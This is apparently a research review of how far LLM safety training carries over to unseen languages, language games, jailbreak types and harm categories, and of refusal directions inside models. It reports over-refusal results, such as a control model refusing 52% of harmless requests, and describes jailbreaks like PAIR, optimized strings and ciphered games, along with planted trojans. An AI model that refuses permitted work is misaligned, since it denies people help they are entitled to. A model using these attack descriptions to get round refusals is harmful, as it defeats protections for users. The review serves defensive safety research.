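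Another possibility is that the new data only strengthened refusals that already reached Basque, since all three models had been through their developers' safety training. The researchers also trained a version of Apertus that came straight from pretraining, and it failed an average of 1.5% of the time over the 59 languages other than English. They did not report the unseen languages separately for this version. But even if all the remaining failures had been in the 16 unseen languages, the average there would have been 59 × 1.5% ÷ 16, or about 5.5%. That is half the 11.0% failure rate that the developers' own safety training had reached in those languages, so the transfer didn't depend on that training.

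The models may also have learned to recognize the style of the templates, since training and test requests came from the same process. But style probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because Llama's average failure rate outside English also fell from 3.3% to 0.9% on MultiJail, which other researchers wrote and translated. This result adds little evidence about unseen languages, because training included eight of MultiJail's nine languages other than English.

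### Six trained languages and four unseen ones

A repair can also carry over from far fewer languages. In *ACTR*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, on translations of 700 jailbreak requests in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. A judge model gave a reward of one point whenever an answer agreed with the safety judgment in the trained model's reasoning, whether or not the answer was safe. They then tested the models on MultiJail in four languages that are not closely related to any of the six.

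| Unseen language | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 62.86% → 1.27% | 8.25% → 3.49% |
| Javanese | 12.70% → 0.63% | 10.79% → 8.57% |
| Bulgarian | 11.75% → 0.95% | 10.79% → 5.40% |
| Vietnamese | 6.67% → 2.22% | 7.62% → 5.08% |

Qwen's result is consistent with a general repair. Its average over the four held-out languages fell from 23.5% to 1.3%, which is no higher than in trained languages such as Korean (1.9%) and Bengali (4.1%). Swahili accounts for most of the drop, but the average for the other three languages also fell, from 10.4% to 1.3%.

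Gemma's result is closer to the middle of the range. Its failure rate ended between 0.6% and 1.3% in Chinese, Korean and Bengali, but between 3.5% and 8.6% in the unseen languages, with little improvement in Javanese. The two models trained on the same requests in the same languages, so how far a repair generalizes seems to depend on the model as well as the data. Gemma also started with a lower failure rate, so its remaining failures may have been on harder requests.

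Over-refusal again matters a great deal. Zhang, Yu and colleagues updated only a small set of the model's parameters, chosen for their apparent role in connecting its reasoning to its answer. As a control, they updated an equally large random set instead. On MultiJail, attacks succeeded almost as rarely against the control version of Qwen (1.90%) as against the main one (1.63%). But the control version refused 52% of the harmless requests in a separate test, while the main version refused only 6.4%, a difference that attack success rates alone would not have shown.

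That separate test is in English. Qwen went from answering 198 of MultiJail's 315 harmful requests in Swahili to answering four. Without a set of harmless Swahili requests, it's hard to know how much of that drop came from Qwen getting better at recognizing harmful requests and how much from refusing requests because they were in Swahili.

### Deliberative alignment and what followed

OpenAI had claimed as early as December 2024 that deliberative alignment, its own training method for its o-series reasoning models, generalized broadly. The method trains a model to recall the safety policy and reason about it before answering.

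OpenAI started with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It showed this model the policy, had it generate safety examples, and then deleted the policy text from them. A reward model that was also given the policy filtered the examples for fine-tuning and later scored new answers during reinforcement learning. No person had to write or label the answers.

Reasoning about a policy before answering should plausibly work in unfamiliar languages and codes, provided the model's decision follows its reasoning. A policy against helping with weapons doesn't mention Base64 or Swahili, so a model that works out what a request means and compares that meaning with the policy should reach the same decision whatever form the request takes. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that models sometimes reasoned safely and then gave an unsafe answer, mostly outside English.

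OpenAI reported that, on the benchmarks it chose, o1 resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also reported "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios". The announcement gives no scores for that generalization and doesn't specify which languages or encodings the training left out, so the claim is weaker evidence than the MSafeTemp figures. The example of o1 decoding and refusing a ROT13 request is also weaker evidence, because o1's training data may have included ciphers.

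In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the method worked well for ordinary refusals but pointed out that people had designed the test jailbreaks against models trained without it. New attacks could target the reasoning. The past-tense results were already a warning, because o1-preview had reasoned about those requests and still missed most of them.

Later work on related methods gives a mixed picture:

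- *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that plain refusal training generalizes poorly to unfamiliar attacks, and that training a model to reason from guidelines does better.
- Jin, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, tried deliberative alignment on open models with weaker reasoning. Training on varied example cases generalized better than relying on a fixed list of rules.
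- *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that models trained this way can keep unsafe behaviors from the model they started as.
- Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three small open models to copy o1-mini's refusals, hoping to protect them in other languages. As the title reports, it made them less safe.

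The last result is the opposite of MSafeTemp's, even though both teams trained small models on another model's refusals. The general method therefore does not guarantee either outcome.

BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small experiment closer to the kind one would want from OpenAI. It compared training on safety reasoning data in English alone with training on the same kind of data in translation. On the JailbreakBench test, where a higher score is safer, the original model scored 0.570 and the model trained with only English data scored 0.754. Translating the prompts raised the score to 0.832, and translating the reasoning as well raised it to 0.842. English data alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain. The version with translated reasoning often did better on English tests too, which would be surprising if models had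 to learn safety separately in each language.

### Language games

The results are much worse for invented ways of writing. A language game disguises ordinary words according to a rule, as Pig Latin does. Long, Peng and colleagues built games with adjustable rules in *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026), which let them make variants as close to an existing game as they liked. They also automated the search for variants that got past a model's safety training.

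Long and colleagues tested safety training as a repair and found that training on one form of a game did not protect a model against other forms, even when the change was minimal. They conclude that this kind of training is highly specific to the format of its examples.

This result and the results for languages are hard to explain together by distance from the training data alone. The repair carried over to Basque but not to the slightly altered game, even though the altered game looks, on the surface, far more like the original than Basque looks like anything in MSafeTemp's training data.

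One possible reason is the breadth of the training. A model trained on harmful requests in a single disguise can learn to refuse whatever looks like that disguise, and nothing in its training penalizes the shortcut. When the requests come in 43 languages, the only pattern that simple is the harmful content itself. If this is the explanation, training on dozens of games should protect a model against new ones.

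Alternatively, the difference may lie in pretraining. Models have read a lot of Basque and have learned how it relates to other languages. A newly invented game is absent from their pretraining text, so they can follow it only by applying the rule as they go. If so, training on more games might not help much. BlueDot's result favors this explanation a little, since training in English alone, with no breadth, still improved safety in other languages. A direct test would train one model on many games and another on a few, then test both on the same new game.

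Until someone shows that training on many variants also protects against the ones left out, developers can't rely on patching variants one at a time. A game whose rule has five settings, each with ten possible values, comes in 100,000 versions. There are only about 7,000 languages, and an attacker can't easily make up another that a model will understand. Common codes such as Base64 probably fall between games and languages, because pretraining data includes them, but much less of them than of any major language.

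### Defenses that carry over only in part

A language gap that looks closed on plain harmful requests can reopen when someone adds a jailbreak. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. Claude Sonnet 4 answered between 1.5% and 6% of plain harmful requests in every language. The paper then added a known jailbreak that its inventors had tuned against GPT-4o. With the jailbreak, Sonnet answered none of the requests in English, but 44% in Turkish and 45% in Chinese. GPT-4o's rate ranged from 5% in Turkish to 82% in Bengali.

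Atil and colleagues also tried two simple defenses. The first was to instruct the model to check its own answer for safety. On HarmBench, the source of MSafeTemp's test requests, this cut GPT-4o's unsafe answers by at least two thirds in every language, with or without a jailbreak. The effect on the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B varied widely. Its unsafe answers to plain requests fell by 82% in Swahili but more than doubled in English. Atil and colleagues think the smaller model was worse at following the instruction. Across all the models, the languages that were least safe before the defense mostly remained so after it.

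Their other defense was a small classifier that reads an answer and blocks it if it seems unsafe. They trained it only on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, so its training included no other models and no jailbreaks. It still caught about 90% of the unsafe answers that other models gave to plain requests, but only slightly more than half of the answers it flagged were unsafe. This was partly because the other models gave fewer unsafe answers, so false alarms made up a larger share of the flagged answers. The classifier was more precise on answers to jailbreaks. It was trained and tested on the same ten languages, so these results don't show how well it would work in a language left out of training.

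### How much a chosen family can show

For natural languages, the local-patch reading is now hard to defend, because so many unrelated languages improved without any examples of their own. But the failure rate in other unseen languages may be higher than MSafeTemp's 2% to 3%. Ten of the 16 unseen languages tested are European and only two are African. Most of the world's languages have far less text online than Zulu, the weakest of the 16 for two of the three models. A model that barely knows a language is less able to give useful help in it, which limits the danger somewhat. The greatest risk is probably in languages that a model knows well enough to answer in, but not well enough for its refusals to apply.

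For language games, the evidence so far suggests that training on one game does not cover its close variants. A developer could not have predicted this from the idea of a family alone, and one who had seen only the MSafeTemp results might reasonably have expected the opposite. It seems that people have to test each family to know whether a repair generalizes within it.

The researchers also chose these families in advance. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag left Zulu out of the training, but they already knew that language mattered and had built a dataset around it, so Zulu was a new case of a shift they had anticipated. Researchers can't hold out a family they haven't thought of. The nearest substitute is to train on some known families and test on a very different known one.

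## Experiments that train on some kinds of attack and test on others

Computer vision researchers trained image classifiers on one kind of attack and tested them on others years before anyone tried to get around chatbots' refusals. An attack on an image classifier changes a picture, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers generate such pictures during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly.

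Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well training on one attack protects a classifier against unforeseen attacks, meaning attacks unknown to the designer of the defense. They trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks, which included faint changes to every pixel, warping, and artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 on their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, means that a classifier is as accurate under an attack as the best model trained on that attack. Averaged over six unforeseen attacks, an ordinary classifier scored 14.0. The best classifier trained on either of the two standard attacks scored 50.7, so training on a different attack gave about two fifths of the improvement that training on the same attack would have given.

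Training against stronger versions of one attack could also make classifiers more vulnerable to others. One standard attack limits how much any single pixel can change, and Kang and colleagues trained separate classifiers with different limits. As the limit rose from 4 to 16, the classifiers' score against that attack rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but their average score against the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Someone who tested only against the attack used in training would have chosen the limit of 16.

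### Attacking a model's internal states

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to do without examples of the failure altogether. A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, its internal state, to the next. Latent adversarial training first runs an ordinary example x through the early layers f to get the state f(x). It then searches for a small change δ to that state that makes the output of the remaining layers g as wrong as possible. Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters so that the output is closer to correct despite the change. Over many examples, the training solves

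min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where θ stands for the parameters, y is the correct output, L measures the error and ε limits the size of the change. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form but adds δ to x.

The idea is that a model's internal states are more compact and abstract than its inputs. Countless inputs may set off a given failure, too many for developers to search through, but changing the internal state may set off the same failure directly. Some of the changed states could never result from a real input. Casper and colleagues consider that an advantage because it lets the training cover failures for which nobody has found an input.

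To test this, Casper and colleagues first planted trojans, which are bad behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. They then trained the models further on clean data without triggers, using either ordinary or latent adversarial training. For an image classifier, they also tested 18 kinds of attack that they had left out of training. They scored each method by the trade-off it allowed between accuracy on normal images and resistance to attack. By that measure, latent training improved resistance to the held-out attacks 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch in the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features. For a text classifier, it was about 1% on both held-out attacks and trojans, so the large gains in vision are weak evidence of similar gains in language. Casper and colleagues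 also chose which layer to attack by comparing results across layers, and if that comparison included the held-out attacks, the figures are somewhat inflated.

Some of the training made unforeseen failures worse. Ordinary adversarial training left most of the image classifiers more vulnerable to the held-out attacks than before. Some configurations of both methods also made a language model more susceptible to trojans planted in it. Even a local patch should leave a model's behavior on other inputs unchanged, so these results are worse than we would expect under either reading of a closed gap. A developer who has repaired one family therefore can't assume that the model is at least as safe as before on the others.

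### From plain requests to jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a recent experiment on language models, found far more transfer than the image experiments did. Its defense leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and adjusts the outputs of its attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. It learns which fifth of the heads to adjust and how much to scale each one's output, by a factor between one fifth and five, depending on the text the model is reading.

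Obidov and colleagues trained the defense on only 30 examples, half of them harmful. They tested five open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on plain harmful requests and eight kinds of jailbreak. In the main version, the harmful examples were a mix of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, and requests followed by a string of characters found by automated search. Other versions used only one kind of harmful example. The table gives averages over the five models. The rejection rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model refused, or 100% minus the attack success rate.

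| Harmful examples in training | Rejection rate, all nine kinds | Harmless requests answered | Over-refusal on borderline requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| Search strings only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.58% | 97.7% | 10.1% |
| All three, with ordinary fine-tuning instead | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% |

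For two kinds of jailbreak, training on plain requests alone gave about nine tenths of the reduction in failure rate that training on the jailbreak itself gave, compared with two fifths for the image classifiers. Plain requests cut the failure rate on search strings from 30.5% to 4.4%, while training on search strings cut it to 1.9%. For human-written jailbreaks, the rate fell from 42.8% to 5.6% with plain requests and to 1.1% with the jailbreaks themselves.

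The difference may be partly because many of these jailbreaks are close to a plain request. Six of the eight add an optimized string to an ordinary harmful request, which stays readable. A model that refuses the request more firmly should then also refuse it with a string attached. But the defense also worked against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers. Training on plain requests alone raised the rejection rate for PAIR from 48.9% to 93.8%.

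The attacks on image classifiers were also harder to resist in one respect, because the attacker optimized them against the defended model. When Obidov and colleagues optimized PAIR and the string search against the defended models, the rejection rate on those two attacks fell from 94.7% to 85.2%, so failures to reject nearly tripled. That rate was still higher than the undefended models' 59.2%.

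The last row of the table is an example of a misleading result on held-out attacks. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 30 examples did as well as the new defense on harmful prompts, but it left the models unable to answer most harmless ones. It also reduced four of the five models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test to about chance.

All five models already refused most plain harmful requests before this training, and the refusals they learned from were based on their own earlier refusals. The defense may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse without teaching the models anything new about what is harmful. That could explain why so few examples were enough, and it might explain why the result differs from that of Long and colleagues, who found that training on one language game didn't protect a model against close variants. A stronger tendency to refuse doesn't help much if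 the model has to decode a message before it can recognize the request. None of the tests by Obidov and colleagues used ciphers, other languages or changes of tense, so they don't show whether the defense would close the gaps that developers have had to repair one by one.

### Training on the parts of an attack

Another approach teaches a model the tricks from which people build attacks. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined thirteen known jailbreaks and identified 21 basic operations that hide what a request is for, such as replacing words or translating them. They first fine-tuned models to read the whole prompt, check any suspicious part for these operations and work out the real aim before answering. They then used reinforcement learning that gave the models extra reward for proposing operations not on the list.

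Three attacks counted as seen, because the listed operations largely covered them, and four counted as unseen. On one set of harmful requests, the unseen attacks worked an average of 92% of the time against the original Qwen2.5 7B and 4.2% of the time after training. The seen attacks worked 0.7% of the time after training. Over-refusal also fell, from 15.1% to 8.2%, so the model was not just refusing more of everything. The paper's breakdown by training stage suggests that fine-tuning alone left the unseen attacks at about 25%, and that reinforcement learning without the extra reward lowered this to 15%. Those two figures are less certain because the breakdown seems to mix up results from Qwen and Llama.

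In the more informative experiment, Pu and colleagues trained on operations from two or three of five attacks and tested on the rest. Training on operations from ReNeLLM and CodeAttack protected well against the attacks left out, while training on operations from PAIR and FlipAttack gave much less protection. They think the first pair worked better because ReNeLLM and CodeAttack place a request inside a scenario and map its content onto something else, which resembles how one of the other attacks works.

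A low failure rate on held-out attacks partly reflects which attacks the researchers chose to hold out. Five attacks can be split in 20 ways if two or three are used for training and the rest for testing, and an experiment that reports only one split may have used an easy one. Protection also depends on structure shared by the training and test attacks, which suggests that it extends more reliably to new combinations of familiar tricks than to a trick unlike any in the training.

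### Kinds of harm that are rare in training

Safety training can also fail to generalize to kinds of harm it seldom covers, even when the request is in plain English. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) studied this in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, using three open models with their built-in refusals removed. Any safety the models showed must therefore have come mostly from the new training, which was not true in the AttentionSwitch experiment.

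Kumar and colleagues started with a standard method that shows a model pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, and trains it to make the safe one more likely. They kept the pairs but changed their order. They treated a pair as easy if the model's own answer already resembled the safe answer more than the unsafe one. They then trained in three stages, from easy to hard, and introduced harder pairs gradually within each stage. After each stage, the updated model became the baseline for measuring further changes.

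They then looked separately at harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests. Together, these categories made up 14% of the training requests and 39% of the test requests.

| Harm categories | Harmful answers after standard training | Harmful answers after easy-to-hard training |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| Common in training | 16.5% | 4.4% |

Kumar and colleagues emphasize that harmful answers fell most for the rare categories, by 22 percentage points against 12 for the others. The relative reductions were almost the same, at 75% and 73%. Requests from the rare categories were 1.8 times as likely as other requests to get a harmful answer under the standard method, and 1.7 times as likely under the new one. The new method made the models safer in both groups but did little to close the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar harms. Training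 also included some examples from the rare categories, so the experiment doesn't test a kind of harm that was left out entirely.

The same change of order reduced the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%, with almost no over-refusal. About one attempt in five still succeeded, but the comparison shows that the training data alone doesn't determine how far safety training generalizes. Two developers could cover the same requests and end up with models that behave quite differently under an attack neither had included. The method made little difference on the original versions of the three models, which already had safety training, because they rarely failed these tests.

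### GPT-6 Astra

Developers of the largest models have also begun to report results on held-out attacks. The jailbreak test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* report inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests, so a good score could simply mean that the company had trained against them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two more demanding tests, both run without the filters that normally add protection.

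The first is a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI used attacker models, such as its automated system GPT-Red, to write prompts designed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data. OpenAI says that Astra refuses these prompts at high rates because its training was effective.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. A combined score like this can hide a large difference between familiar and held-out attackers. If half of the requests came from a held-out attacker, Astra could have refused 91.5% of both halves, or all of the familiar half and only 83% of the held-out half.

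The comparison with Sol is also less impressive than it looks. As OpenAI points out, the attackers wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, writes that Astra "gets to 'move last'". A fair comparison would require new prompts written against Astra with the same effort.

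OpenAI's second test comes closer to that. Its attackers converse with the model and change strategy in response to its answers. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts, which becomes very demanding as n grows. OpenAI held all these attackers out of training and describes them as "quite different" from the ones it trained against.

Astra did better than earlier models, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that its robustness generalizes. This is probably the best evidence of its kind for a leading model, because the attackers were held out and could adapt. But Mowshowitz notes that the worst-case results are still far from 100% and expects that anyone determined enough can jailbreak the model, although outside monitoring may catch them. The attackers also came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, which looks for weaknesses by attacking the system, so attackers and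 defenders may share assumptions about what an attack looks like. Outsiders can't check how different the attackers were.

Gray Swan's outside tests of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra don't show which attacks resembled something in OpenAI's training, so they measure overall resistance better than they measure generalization.

### How new is a held-out attack?

Researchers have to know about an attack to hold it out, and they may have known about it while designing the defense. Pu and colleagues could have unintentionally chosen a list of operations that suited the later attacks. They date all four of their unseen attacks to 2025, but their reference for FlipAttack is from 2024.

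Held-out attacks can also be similar to attacks used in training. Of the six kinds of jailbreak that Obidov and colleagues left out of their main experiment, five search for strings of text, as one of the training attacks did, and one of those five extends that training attack. Only PAIR works on a clearly different principle. Their version with plain requests avoids this problem because its training included no jailbreaks, so its 96.44% is stronger evidence than the main version's 96.58%.

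As with held-out languages, an attack that is new to the defense may not be new to the original model, whose developers may have trained it against attacks that were public at the time. Starting with models that had lost their refusals, as Kumar and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the models keep what they learned in pretraining.

Held-out attacks can also influence a defense through the choice of settings. If researchers try twenty versions and keep the one that does best on the held-out attacks, they have partly fitted the defense to those attacks. Obidov and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings based only on the three kinds of attack used in training. Kang and colleagues advised others not to train against the six attacks in their benchmark. This advice becomes harder to follow as a benchmark becomes better known, because anyone designing a defense will have seen its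 attacks.

These experiments would be more useful if they tried many splits between training and test attacks and reported how similar the attacks were. Kang and colleagues did part of this. They trained models against each of the eight attacks separately and tested every model on all eight. A similar grid for language models could include languages, ciphers, changes of tense, role-play and optimized strings. If protection fell steadily as the test attacks became less like the training attacks, researchers who had seen a new attack could roughly guess how well a model would resist it. If protection fell abruptly, as the results for language games suggest it sometimes does, even that rough guess would be unreliable.

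### Testing on attacks invented after training

The clearest way to ensure that nobody trained a model against an attack is to invent the attack after training ends. GPT-4o did very badly in the past-tense study, which was an unplanned test of this kind because OpenAI had released the model before Andriushchenko and Flammarion published the attack.

Published attacks are a biased sample, however, because researchers seldom write papers about attacks that fail. GPT-4o may have resisted fifty other rewordings that researchers tried but never reported. To estimate how often a model fails on new kinds of input, testers would have to decide in advance how many new families of attack to try and then report every result, including failed attacks.

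The number of attack families matters more than the number of prompts. Obidov and colleagues used 235 prompts for each kind of attack, which is enough to measure that attack's success rate fairly precisely. But they had only nine observations for predicting how a model will do on the next kind of attack, and several of those were closely related. A better test might have thirty new families with fifty harmful prompts each, plus harmless requests in every new form.

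The people inventing the attacks should work outside the company that trained the model. A third party would compare their attacks with the training data and set aside any that were too similar. The developer would have to show its training data to that third party, which is probably the hardest part to arrange. The inventors would also need to be able to adapt each attack to the model, since the AttentionSwitch results show how much a fixed prompt can understate the danger.

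OpenAI already uses new material to test what its models can do. By Mowshowitz's account, Astra scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. The company therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. It also built some of Astra's alignment evaluations after training. Jailbreak tests could likewise use attacks newer than the model, though each new model would need a new set.

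## What safety training changes inside the model

If safety training in Korean and Croatian also leads a model to refuse harmful requests in Basque, the model must process the three languages alike in some way. Researchers can look for this shared processing in the model's internal states. The training may have connected Basque requests to an internal representation of harm that the model already used for other languages. If it had instead added a separate rule for each language, there would be little reason to expect refusals in a language left out of the training.

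### How researchers find a refusal direction

An internal state made up of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change, in which some numbers rise and others fall in set proportions. To find one for refusal, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average the internal states for each set, and subtract:

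r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests).

Each layer and text position gives a different candidate for r. Researchers test each candidate by setting the state's component along it to zero while the model runs, and they keep the one whose removal reduces refusals most. Adding r makes the model refuse more, even when the request is harmless. These interventions show that r affects refusal and isn't merely correlated with it.

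These interventions can also test whether refusal works the same way in different languages. If a model had separate refusal rules for English and Korean, removing the English refusal direction would leave its Korean refusals intact.

### One direction in many languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* reports this test in 14 languages, on models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The researchers estimated each direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested it on 572 other harmful requests. Removing the English direction made the models much more compliant in every language. Directions estimated in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, pushing compliance close to or above 90% in the other languages where the models normally refused. Adding the English direction made the models less compliant. Gemma 2 9B then complied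 with no harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

Such models still fail in some languages, even though refusal works the same way in all of them. The paper's explanation is that a harmful request has to move the model's internal state far enough along the refusal direction, and outside English it often doesn't. Harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate clusters in English but overlapped more in other languages. The harmful requests that the models answered lay between the two clusters.

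The paper's clustering scores, where higher means better separation, support this only in part. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. But it scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though it complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba and refused nearly all of them in German. Changing the internal states directly gives better evidence. Shifting the states of refused requests toward those of successful ones made 20% to 70% of the refused requests succeed, and the reverse shift made the model refuse nearly all the requests it had answered.

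Yoruba was the only truly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in English and Belarusian after Ivanova removed a direction estimated in each language.

| Direction removed | Compliance in English | Compliance in Belarusian |
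|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% |
| English | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 90% or more |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% |

The unmodified model complied with 88% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. If a model hardly ever refuses in a language, a direction computed from the difference between harmful and harmless requests in that language captures little about refusal. Ivanova concludes that directions from such languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems slightly too strong for Tajik, whose direction nearly tripled compliance in Belarusian. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

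So the model can, at least sometimes, refuse in Bashkir by the same means as in English. This doesn't show that it recognizes harm in Bashkir, because adding the direction pushes it to refuse any request.

Damage to a shared mechanism can also spread. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests this by training Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on harmful English text and evaluating it in eight languages. It concludes that shared multilingual circuits can carry safety failures from one language to others.

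### One factor behind different harms

Refusals might also share a mechanism across kinds of harm. Zhang, Patel and colleagues, whose 61 model configurations often failed most in English, looked for this using factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying factors are needed to explain a table of results. Their table recorded which requests each configuration answered safely. The largest factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next one on the MultiJail test set, but only 3.31 times as much on the XSafety test set. A common rule of thumb treats any ratio above 3 as a sign of a single dominant factor.

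The result is a pattern across models, though it has been interpreted as a shared mechanism inside them. A company that trains carefully against weapons requests probably trains carefully against fraud too, so its models would do well on both even if they handled the two by separate means. The 61 configurations were also variants of only 16 models.

The factor is still useful for prediction. Zhang, Patel and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gives each configuration an overall safety score and adjusts for the request and the language. They measured its predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The statistical model reached 0.940, and 0.875 when they left a whole language out of the fitting. A model's safety in known languages is therefore a good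 predictor of its safety in another one, at least among the ten languages of this test.

### Recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps

A model could recognize a harmful request in Swahili and still answer it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that recognizing harm and refusing happen in different parts of a multilingual model. In the middle layers, the language of a request becomes hard to identify, and harm shows up in nearly the same direction in English and several Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The change that produces a refusal is largest in later layers and is almost unrelated to the harm direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10.

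Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that when a model fails to refuse a harmful request in a low-resource language, it often still represents the request as harmful. Across three open models and 23 languages, average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. Yet a direction in the models' activations that tracks harm, estimated only from the high-resource languages, still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, usually with an AUC above 0.85. Harmful requests in those other languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses.

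If that is the whole problem, lowering the threshold is enough to fix it. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal states and reset its threshold with a few examples from the new language. They added the harm direction when the classifier labeled a request harmful and removed it when the label was harmless. With 32 examples of each kind, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests reached 54.5 points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods.

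For Gemma, adding one low-resource language to the classifier's training and testing it on another worked almost as well as adding the test language itself, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.908 against 0.912. For Llama, using a different language lowered the score from 0.804 to 0.628. In Gemma, at least, these languages seem to share a fault that one general repair can fix.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, think this picture is too optimistic. The harmless requests in such studies are usually everyday instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a classifier can separate them by wording alone. They trained classifiers on a model's internal states in English, once with easy harmless requests and once with requests that sound dangerous but aren't. They then tested the classifiers in nine other languages. These are some of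 the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Language | Easy harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the classifier barely separated harmful requests from harmless ones that resembled them. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results. This suggests that the model has partly lost the information about what makes a request harmful, and that changing the threshold could not fully restore it.

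Poor translation may explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda used a small translation model, and a translation error can easily spoil a request that differs from a harmful one by only a word or two. They point out that Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same when translated back into English, although the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. This is some evidence against translation as the cause, but a score for the whole text can miss an error in the one word that matters. The paper also describes both halves of the harder test as safe requests at one point, probably by mistake, since the source, XSTest, contrasts safe requests with unsafe ones.

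### Four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used better translations, which native speakers corrected. They also rewrote the requests to fit local culture. They worked in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each language they computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests, d, and measured how much of the English refusal direction r it retained:

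retained share = (r · d) / (r · r).

A value of 100% would mean that a harmful request moves the model as far toward refusal as it does in English. For the literal translations, eleven of the twelve model-language pairs in the main table fell between −7.4% and 8.6%. The exception was Llama in Swahili, at 27.3%, where refusal was also somewhat better. Literal and localized versions of the requests produced very similar differences, so cultural wording wasn't the main problem.

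The two studies measured different things, which partly explains how Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful requests from harmless ones when so little of the signal remained. A shift one tenth as large as in English is still easy to detect if individual requests vary even less than that, though it may be far too small to trigger a refusal. But this can't explain the negative values, which mean that harmful requests moved the model slightly away from refusal. The studies also used different requests and read different layers of Llama, layer 10 in one and layer 16 in the other.

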